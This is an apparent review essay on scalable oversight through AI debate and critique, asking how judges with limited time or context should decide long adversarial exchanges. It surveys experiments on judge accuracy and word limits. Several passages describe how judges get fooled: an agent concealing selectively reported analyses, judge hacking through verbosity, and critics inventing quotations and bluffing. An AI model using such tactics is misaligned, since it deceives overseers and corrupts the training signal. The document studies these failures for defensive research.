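# How judges who cannot read everything should decide long adversarial exchanges in AI oversight

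## Debate, critique and the judge who cannot read everything

Debate and critique are two ways of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check alone. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. In critique, one system produces an answer, another argues that the answer is flawed, and the judge then accepts or rejects it. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Sometimes people want only a verdict on one piece of work. More often researchers want a training signal: a developer turns many such verdicts into rewards, and the systems learn to give answers that survive attack. (Another technique also goes by the name of debate, in which several models discuss a problem and settle it by majority vote. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, that is a different thing from arguing before a judge.)

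A supervisor without an opponent's help ends up rewarding whatever looks good. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which invites lazy and incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people score a model's outputs, has the same weakness, because the model learns to sound truthful if those people cannot tell true from false. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a deliberate worst case of this, which they called consultancy, as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears from nobody else.

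Suppose an AI agent spends several days on a research question and delivers a long report. A second AI system, the critic, objects that the agent ran the analysis many ways and reported only the version that came out well. The agent denies it, and the two argue at length. The transcript is everything they say to each other and to the judge. The record is the transcript plus the material they argue about (the report, the code, the agent's logs). The record runs to thousands of pages, and the judge has an hour to review it.

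Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, motivate their work with a very similar case, an agent doing quantitative social science. One unstated requirement is that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse the most surprising one. The finished report might look the same whether or not the agent had done this, but the evidence is in the logs.

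### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim, which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the best way to win is to be honest. Once training has succeeded, the agents can answer questions without debating.

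In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the statement before it, and an agent that switches to a new line of argument loses, so the agents do not survey the beaches, the February weather or the merits of Hawaii.

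All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and the reason an answer is right may be the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone. In a debate, according to slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the two debaters understand the full tree and the human verifies a single path through it. That path is evidence about the rest because a strong opponent chose the replies and would have raised a better objection if there were one elsewhere in the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

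This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he picks until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes forty rounds, and the judge does some addition and one primality test.

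In the general version, from complexity theory, the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle only questions in the class P. If one system may supply supporting evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then give a reply y, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the two sides alternate for a polynomial number of turns and play optimally, H can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

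Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters are limited, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. These are wrong arguments with many steps, in which neither debater can efficiently find the faulty step. Theorists have also kept studying the judge's workload, and in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how few bits of a transcript a judge must inspect.

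The 2018 paper also reports one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its 784 pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results depended on the liar having to name a false digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The setting favours honesty because a player can choose pixels misleadingly but cannot misreport them, whereas a debater arguing in words can misreport the evidence.

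### Judges who read the whole exchange

Most later experiments with language models dropped the tree. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda from researchers at Anthropic and New York University in which the debate is one linear transcript and the judge evaluates all of it, rather than deciding the debate on a single point of dispute. The researchers expected this to make the process less brittle, but acknowledged that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to resolve and others might become impossible to resolve.

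Barnes and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem with human debaters, whose free-form debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, the judge lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters tended to repeat the best part of their case. The team moved to a structured format that narrows the dispute claim by claim, and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

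Researchers who kept the linear transcript mostly limited its length. In Michael and colleagues' study, people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read, backing their claims with short verified quotes. A session averaged about 1,000 words, and the judge paid a small scoring penalty for each extra round. Judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates between models on nine tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate had a clear advantage over a judge answering alone only where the debaters could see a source article that the judge could not. Judges who got the article itself did better than any who heard a debate about it, so debate seems a poor substitute for a source that the judge is able to read.

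More recent work is similar in scale. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy produced no such gain. Results for weaker model judges were mixed, and some got worse.

Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model with a game that is basically critique, despite the paper's title. One player solves a mathematics problem, the other attacks the solution in at most 150 words, and a weaker judge reads both. Without the critic,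 the judge's verdicts grew steadily less reliable as the solver learned what the judge would wrongly accept. Adding the critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy by about two percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but they come from exchanges that a person could read in a few minutes, so they give little direct guidance on exchanges that run to thousands of pages.

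### Time, context and understanding

A bounded judge has less time, context or understanding than the full exchange requires. In practice, a judge can have one of these limits without the others, though people tend to treat them as the same.

The most obvious limit on a judge is time. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, examines a single run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project. The run generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from the 79 sub-agents the main agent deployed. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 650 hours. A judge who reads only the finished report can be misled. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents received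 one lenient acceptance from an automated reviewing tool and much harsher assessments from others, and both relied on the acceptance in their final reports.

Context is how much the judge can hold in view at once. For a model judge, the limit is often a cutoff that somebody wrote into the code for convenience. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the judge gets only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and if the transcript exceeds 12,000 characters, the software keeps the beginning and the end and deletes the middle. If the agent in the running example tried twenty analyses and discarded nineteen, the discarded ones are likely to be in the deleted middle. Human judges have a similar but less strict limit. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide the debate by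 checking that each step follows from its neighbours, but they expect people working this way to be weaker or more prone to error.

A judge with ample time and access to the whole record may still not understand it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where Alice claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. They hope the dispute can be narrowed to an inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean, and they concede that this will leave readers uneasy. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an exchange can lead the judge both to the correct verdict on the stated claim and to a strategically chosen interpretation of the evidence.

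The distinction matters because easing one limit may do nothing for another. A model judge with a larger context window can read the agent's complete logs and still not see why picking the best of twenty analyses is a problem. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges for long computer-use tasks, found that selecting the relevant evidence and working out what it implies both contribute to a sound evaluation. A judge can confirm that the requested output exists and overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable. Easing one limit can even make another worse. A single page from the logs takes little time to read, but it may be harder to understand without the surrounding pages.

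### The comparison with appeals

Courts of appeal have long faced a similar problem. A trial court hears witnesses, receives evidence and decides what happened. An appeals court decides whether the trial court made an error. According to U.S. Courts, the website of the American federal judiciary, the appeals court relies solely on the record of the case, with no new evidence and no witnesses, and generally overturns findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". Usually three judges sit together. The losing party files a written brief to show that the trial court erred, and the winner's brief argues that the court was right or that the error made no difference. More than 80% of federal appeals are decided on the briefs alone. When the judges hear oral argument, each side gets about 15 minutes, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals* page. The workload explains why the process is so brief.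 A caseload table from U.S. Courts shows 717 appeals filed per three-judge panel in 2023, and Levy, in the *Yale Law Journal*, puts the average number of appeals per circuit judge at 329 a year, up from 73 in 1950. The judge in the running example is in a similar position, with the agent's report as the decision under review and the critic as the party appealing.

The most serious limit of the comparison concerns the advocates. A lawyer answers to a court and a licensing body. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, one state's version of a widely adopted rule, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to the court and must correct an earlier one if it was material. The lawyer must also disclose binding legal authority that goes directly against the client, and the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* stresses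 that this applies even when the opponent has failed to find it. An appellate judge who reads only the briefs can rely on these duties a little.

AI debaters have nothing comparable unless somebody builds it. Debate training roughly consists of running a great many debates and reinforcing whatever persuaded the judge. Lawyers also like winning, and clients pay them for it, but courts don't produce lawyers this way. The danger is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think it is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

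Appeals also start from a decision by a neutral person who heard the evidence. In the running example, only the parties arguing have read the logs. But AI debate has some advantages over litigation. Two copies of one model are better matched than most pairs of litigants, and the agents in the 2018 game choose their own positions and may agree, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client.

A judge with an hour can cap what each side submits, as courts do with briefs. The judge can also read excerpts, which are verbatim parts of the record that somebody has selected, or a summary, which restates the record in new and fewer words. All three are forms of compression, since each puts less than the full record before the judge. The judge could instead check a single disputed step and decide the case on it, as in the 2018 proposal, where the debaters narrow their dispute until they reach a claim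 simple enough to judge directly. Or the judge could defer to someone who has read more, under a rule (lawyers call it a standard of review) that fixes how much deference is due. All of these methods save reading, but each also changes which skills win. For example, a critic who is right about the nineteen discarded analyses could still lose to an agent that writes the better two pages.

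## What happens to a judge's accuracy as the exchange gets longer

A word limit or a summary lowers a judge's accuracy only if the judge would have done better with the full text. Judges do seem to do better with the full source material. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, even the weakest judge model did best when it read the source article. But when researchers have lengthened the arguments about the source material, judges have mostly gained little accuracy and have sometimes become less accurate.

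### Adding a round

The first tests used people. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 194 online workers answered two-option questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with 90 seconds for each question. The workers had either the story alone, the story with short excerpts that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with the excerpts and an argument of up to 500 characters for each side. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and excerpts, so adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, because accuracy in a pilot hardly changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds, and most workers in the main study answered before the timer ran out.

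One possible reason was that each writer had argued for one answer without replying to the other side. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a round of rebuttals. It kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered once after the opening arguments, when they were right 72.8% of the time, and again after the rebuttals, when they were right 72.2% of the time. When they had the story and the excerpts but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The arguments did make judges confidently wrong more often, but this effect disappeared once the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure.

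Judges in both studies could look at the story, which limits how much an argument can add. Debates have worked better when the judge cannot see the passage. Still, the second study fairly tests whether a reply helps a judge who has already heard the opening cases, and it found no sign that replies help.

Experiments with models suggest the same thing. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four judge models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 128 questions for each task. Cutting the debate from three turns to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for debate, but thought that trained debaters might learn to make better use of the later turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some evidence on this, reporting that judges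 were about equally accurate with a model trained for two-turn debates and one trained for single-turn debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a more recent paper, isolates the effect of rebuttals. One model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer. Each then makes an opening speech and a rebuttal, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the answer. The paper calls this debate, but it is close to critique. The researchers ran 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In the three pairings where the critic helped, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, and the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the other two pairings, the critic did not help, whether or not there were rebuttals.

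This is good evidence that one critique is enough for labelling a finished answer, at least where the judge can check the answer directly. It is weaker evidence about training, because a critic who expects a reply has a reason not to overclaim in the first critique, and an experiment on untrained models would probably not show that benefit.

The sharpest decline was in marking school essays. Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MADRAG*, built a system in which an advocate lists an essay's strengths on one trait, such as its ideas or organisation, a sceptic lists its weaknesses, and a judge gives a score. They measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When the judge read full threads from both sides, a second round cut agreement on the quality of ideas from 0.57 to 0.17 for one set of essays and from 0.48 to 0.14 for the other. When the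 advocate led a single thread, as in the system's normal design, a second round cut agreement on organisation from 0.64 to 0.24 in one set. A few traits held steady or improved slightly.

Keramati and colleagues suspect that longer debates bring verbosity, drift and contradictions, but they did not test this, and each figure comes from a single run. The order of the speakers also had a large effect. When the sceptic led the thread, agreement was close to zero even after one round. A judge scoring an essay must place it on a scale, so further criticism might simply lower the score. That problem is less likely when the judge only has to choose between two answers.

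### Hour-long debates and long lists of arguments

All of these exchanges are short. For *DebateBench*, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) collected 32 competitive debates, each more than an hour long, with inputs averaging 32,000 tokens. They gave three models (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5) the official judging manual and asked them to rank the four teams, rank the eight speakers and score each speech. The models struggled even with the scores, where their results look best. About 70% of their predictions fell within five points of the human judges' score, but the human scores varied so little (standard deviation 2.69 points) that giving every speech the average score would have done at least as well.

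This shows that those models judged long debates badly, but not that length was the cause. The debates were all about equally long, and ranking four teams of skilled speakers would be hard at any length. Judges have done better on short texts. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to rate 631 single speeches, averaging 614 words, and found that some of the models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The difference between the two results may not be due to length, because rating one speech is also a simpler task than weighing eight against each other.

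In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same task with debates of different sizes. They gave the models each debate as a numbered list of arguments, asked them to rank the arguments by strength, and compared the answers with a ranking from a formula. The formula gives every argument the same starting score, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. Stronger attackers lower the score more, and the formula calculates their strength in the same way. The models weren't told which arguments attacked or supported which, so they had to infer this from the text.

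The largest debates came from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, one per act. With the most helpful prompt, the average correlation between the models' ranking and the formula's (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the act with 33 and 0.33 for the act with 39. It was 0.46 for a separate collection of debates with 13 arguments on average. So the models matched the formula more closely on small debates. However, the acts differ in more than length, and the longest was not the hardest. The formula also measures only how arguments fit together, not which side is right.

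Sanayei and colleagues also found that performance fell when they disrupted the order of the discussion, and that the length and position of an argument biased the rankings. Better prompts reduced these biases. The biases may be more worrying for debate than the decline itself, because a debater controls the length of its arguments and, to some extent, their position. If either affects the verdict, training will reward debaters for exploiting it, and this kind of judge hacking can work even on a judge who reads every word.

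The judges in these three studies are models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model could judge an hour-long debate. Even with newer judges, it is difficult to separate the effect of length from everything else that makes a debate hard.

### Which judges gain from an exchange

Some judges gain from hearing an opponent, even if they gain little from hearing more from one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings, comparing critique with a version in which the judge heard only from the model defending its own answer. The scoring gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which is more useful for training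 because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser who also argued for an answer did not produce the same gain.

The successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. Among transcripts where the judge reached a correct verdict, the researchers counted how often it had done some verification of its own. In the successful pairings, the rate with a critic present was 91% or higher. The two unsuccessful judges verified less often once a critic had spoken than when they heard only from the proposer. The rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61–67% to 25–53% for a small Qwen model. These judges summarised the critic's objection when they should have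 checked it.

The length of the exchange probably didn't cause this, since both judges verified more often when the debate included rebuttals than when it stopped at the openings. Hearing a second speaker seems to have made them stop checking. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together in the same two. But anyone planning to use a critic could measure both conditions beforehand.

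The comparison by Carro and colleagues, in which human judges improved, found a similar split among the AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

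These figures probably overstate how well people do relative to the models. The researchers arranged the human groups so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. These judges started below 50%, which left them much more room to improve than the AI judges above, who started at 72% or higher. In another condition, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a general belief that was wrong half the time, so the models also started at around 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. So some AI judges correct themselves through debate, but it is hard to predict which ones from their general ability.

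If weak judges cope badly with argument, the advisers could first settle as much as they can between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions that two models had independently answered differently, with one of them right. In the debate version, each model defended its own answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the two looked for the specific point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. With two weak models as judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B), accuracy averaged 62.1% after collaboration and 49.2% after debate.

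In a further comparison with one pair of advisers, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can get useful information from the advisers' disagreement, while weaker judges find it easier to verify an answer the advisers agree on.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably did little verifying. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so the accuracy was essentially that of the advisers. Always siding with the stronger adviser in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, slightly better than collaboration. The method also assumes that the advisers are broadly honest, which is what oversight is supposed to test. In the running example, an agent that has hidden nineteen discarded analyses would welcome an agreement with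 the critic.

### Forgetting or being persuaded

A judge may do worse after a longer exchange because of losing track of the material, or because of following it but believing a false claim. A larger context window or a good summary could help a judge who loses track. Neither does much for a judge who finds a false claim convincing, and a summary might even make the claim more prominent.

The most informative experiment on this question, in *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), varied both the number of rounds and whether the evidence was true. The researchers gave models factual questions, each with a passage. Half the passages were accurate. In the other half, the researchers had changed only the answer, for example by moving a census from 2006 to 1966. One debater defended the passage's answer and the other defended the answer the model gave from memory. The table shows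 how often the final answer was right after one round and after five.

| Model | True passage, 1 round | True passage, 5 rounds | Altered passage, 1 round | Altered passage, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 24.7% |
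| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% |

As the debate went on, all five judge models became much more accurate when the passage was true and less accurate when it was false. They came to trust the passage more, whether or not it was true. If they had only been losing track of the debate, their accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of passage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have answered 47.7% of the altered questions correctly from memory, but it answered only 24.7% correctly after five rounds of debate.

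Overall accuracy alone would not show this. With equal numbers of true and false passages, Claude Sonnet 3.7's overall accuracy rose from 56% after one round to 62% after five, so the longer debate looks like an improvement. Five rounds would beat one for this model as long as fewer than about 60% of the passages were false. That margin may be comfortable when errors in the evidence are accidental, but it is much less so when a debater can choose which evidence to present, because the judge's job is then to catch the false passages.

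The result does not fully rule out forgetting. A judge who forgot the critic's original objection might rely on the passage because it was the only document available, and that would produce the same pattern. The models are also old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept an altered passage. But the design can be reused with any judge, and it separates the two explanations much better than a single accuracy figure does.

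A judge can lose accuracy even when an exchange is very short. The debates in the study by Carro and colleagues contained at most 600 words, which any of the judges could keep in context, yet Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points. A judge that forgot a debate entirely should return to roughly the answer it gave beforehand, so the debate must have misled or confused Gemma-3-4B.

In the same study, AI judges discussed the case with each other after the debate, which also lengthened the exchange. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels had just as much discussion to follow, so a failure to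 retain it is a poor explanation for what went wrong in the single-model panels.

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a condition in which the two advisers each wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. Judges averaged 57.0% accuracy with this independent advice and 49.2% with debate. On the hardest set of questions, with one pair of advisers, judges did much better with independent advice than with debate or collaboration. The researchers suggest that the effort of tracking a multi-turn exchange may have outweighed its benefits. But judges also had two sets of five turns to read in the independent condition, so the amount of text was probably not the main difference. The back-and-forth itself seems to have made the right answer harder to pick out, perhaps because the replies were difficult to follow or because the adviser with the wrong answer used them well.

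The essay-marking result is harder to interpret. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 of their system's errors and attributed about a third to the judge adopting the debate's framing and another 17.5% to the judge accepting a false claim, which suggests that persuasion was a common problem. However, these errors come from the system's usual single exchange, so they don't show why agreement collapsed when the researchers added a second. Persuasion may have caused the collapse, but so may the length of the judge's prompt, which already included a sample essay for each possible score.

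A more direct test would create two longer versions of the same debate, one adding only neutral repetition of what the parties had already said and the other adding new arguments from the dishonest side. The researchers would then ask the judge what each party had claimed and who was right. A judge who gets the claims wrong has lost track of the material, but one who gets them right and still picks the wrong winner has been persuaded, and being able to read more won't help that judge.

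## Word limits on each side

The simplest way to protect a judge who cannot read everything is to limit how much each side may write. American appeals courts do this largely to save reading time. The best-documented limit in AI debate was instead meant to stop a critic from winning by length alone.

### The limit on appellate briefs

Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limits each side's main written argument, called the principal brief, to 13,000 words. The side that appealed may also file a reply of up to 6,500 words. A party can instead follow page limits of 30 for a principal brief and 15 for a reply. *A Few Words about Word Limits (in Complex Appeals)* (Rokosky, 2026), written for the American Bar Association, gives these limits as of June 2026. No change to them seems to be coming. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) lists the amendments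 under consideration in May 2026, and those to Rule 32 concern only printing and briefs from outsiders to the case.

Most of what a lawyer writes counts towards the limit, including headings, footnotes and quotations, so quoting the evidence leaves fewer words for arguing about it. The exclusions in the Second Circuit's copy of the rule are mostly formalities, such as the cover page, the table of contents, the table of citations, the certificates and the signature block. An addendum that reproduces statutes or regulations is also excluded. In an opinion on FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit held that statements of fact and citations count because the rule does not exclude them.

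A party that needs more space can ask the court for it. According to the rule's text on Counsel Stack, a court may accept a longer brief by local rule or by an order in a particular case, but it must accept any brief within the limits, so every party is guaranteed at least that much space. The Ninth Circuit's local rule allows 14,000 words in every case. In complex cases, the committee that drafts the rules expects courts to grant appropriate requests for more. Its examples, quoted by Rokosky, are a party that must answer several opposing briefs and one that must explain an unusual amount of background.

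Until December 2016 the limits were 14,000 and 7,000 words. *New Word Limits For Federal Appellate Briefs* (Roberts) explains that the higher figure came from a 1998 attempt to convert the old 50-page limit into words. Drafting notes on How Appealing record a suggestion of 14,000 words in total and at most 280 a page, which works out to exactly 50 pages. According to the First Circuit's summary, the committee in 2016 assumed 260 words a page instead, which gives 13,000. The official reason for the cut was therefore to correct the conversion, though the law firm Butler Snow (2016) saw it as an effort to make lawyers write more concisely.

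Roberts reported that appellate lawyers were dismayed and objected that some cases are too complicated for a shorter brief. The final cut was smaller than the 1,500 words originally proposed, and judges could still waive the limit. A 7% cut probably changed few outcomes, but the objection is sound in principle because a flat limit stays the same however many issues a case raises.

Courts do need to save time. Rokosky estimates that a judge can read about one full-length brief an hour, and a standard appeal has two of them plus a reply, 32,500 words in total. He cites an estimate that a judge reads 72 briefs, or 3,000 pages, for each week of argument, which would take 50 hours at a page a minute.

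However, limiting each brief does not limit the total. Rokosky calculates that if two plaintiffs lose and appeal separately against five defendants, the parties may file 169,000 words between them. A developer who assigned ten AI critics to one report and gave each its own word limit would have the same problem.

### A limit on the critic in debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest experimental account of a word limit in AI debate. In the study, a critic attacks solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both the critic and the generator, which writes the solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed during training and rules only on whether the final answer is right. When the judge solves the problems itself, it gets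 about two-thirds of them right. The generator's accuracy starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If a share *r* of the votes goes to the generator, the generator's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so a 6–2 vote for the generator gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The critic has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and loses some reward in proportion to any excess. This penalty is soft, because the critic can still gain by going over the limit if the extra words win enough votes. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.002 per extra word, going 50 words over would reduce the critic's reward by 0.1, but winning one more vote would add 0.125. Only visible text counts toward the limit. Both players can reason in private first, and the solution has no word limit.

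Preliminary runs had no limit on the critic either. Its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer text regardless of its content. In their post about the experiment, they add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. This is probably because a generator that loses whether it is right or wrong has no incentive to be right. They also point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the generator has to write something that will survive any attack.

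With a critic and the word limits in place, the generator's accuracy on problems held out of training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. It reached 77.3% when the researchers replaced the judge with an answer key, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using a weak judge alone and using the answer key. The gain is small, but accuracy also held steady with a critic, whereas without one it fell after its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

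These figures come from four runs with a critic, three without and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each training batch went towards improving the solutions. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking, and perhaps part of the higher peak.

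The experiment gives little guidance on which limit is best. Kenton and colleagues did one run each at 50, 100 and 150 words, and a fourth with a different prompt. The training curves and peaks were similar, so they pooled the runs and gave no separate accuracies. With one run at each limit, only a large difference would have been visible. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues report no results between 150 words and no limit, so the critic might start winning by length at 200 words or at 2,000.

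It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the word limit itself. Both versions of the critic's prompt told it to look for a single error that changes the answer and to ignore minor issues, so the critic's claims were limited as well as its words. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two limits.

Kenton and colleagues tried one limit on the generator, in training without a critic. The generator had to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic, then fell faster. They suspect the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

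### What a word limit does not prevent

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, often in bold and capitals. When the generator could add a short rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage.

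The generator also resorted to capital letters and accusations, so its rebuttals were not good examples of argument. A word limit does little to prevent invented quotations, because they take few words. Software that checks each quotation against the solution would be more useful. The human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues already had to use verified quotes.

Short answers can fool a judge even without quotations. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with a frozen judge and no critic, and cut off every answer at 256 tokens (roughly 190 words). Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. In one pairing where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the rest averaged 183. The answers that fooled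 the judge were fluent solutions with a mistake in them. Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, which suggests that improving the judge may help more than tightening the length limit.

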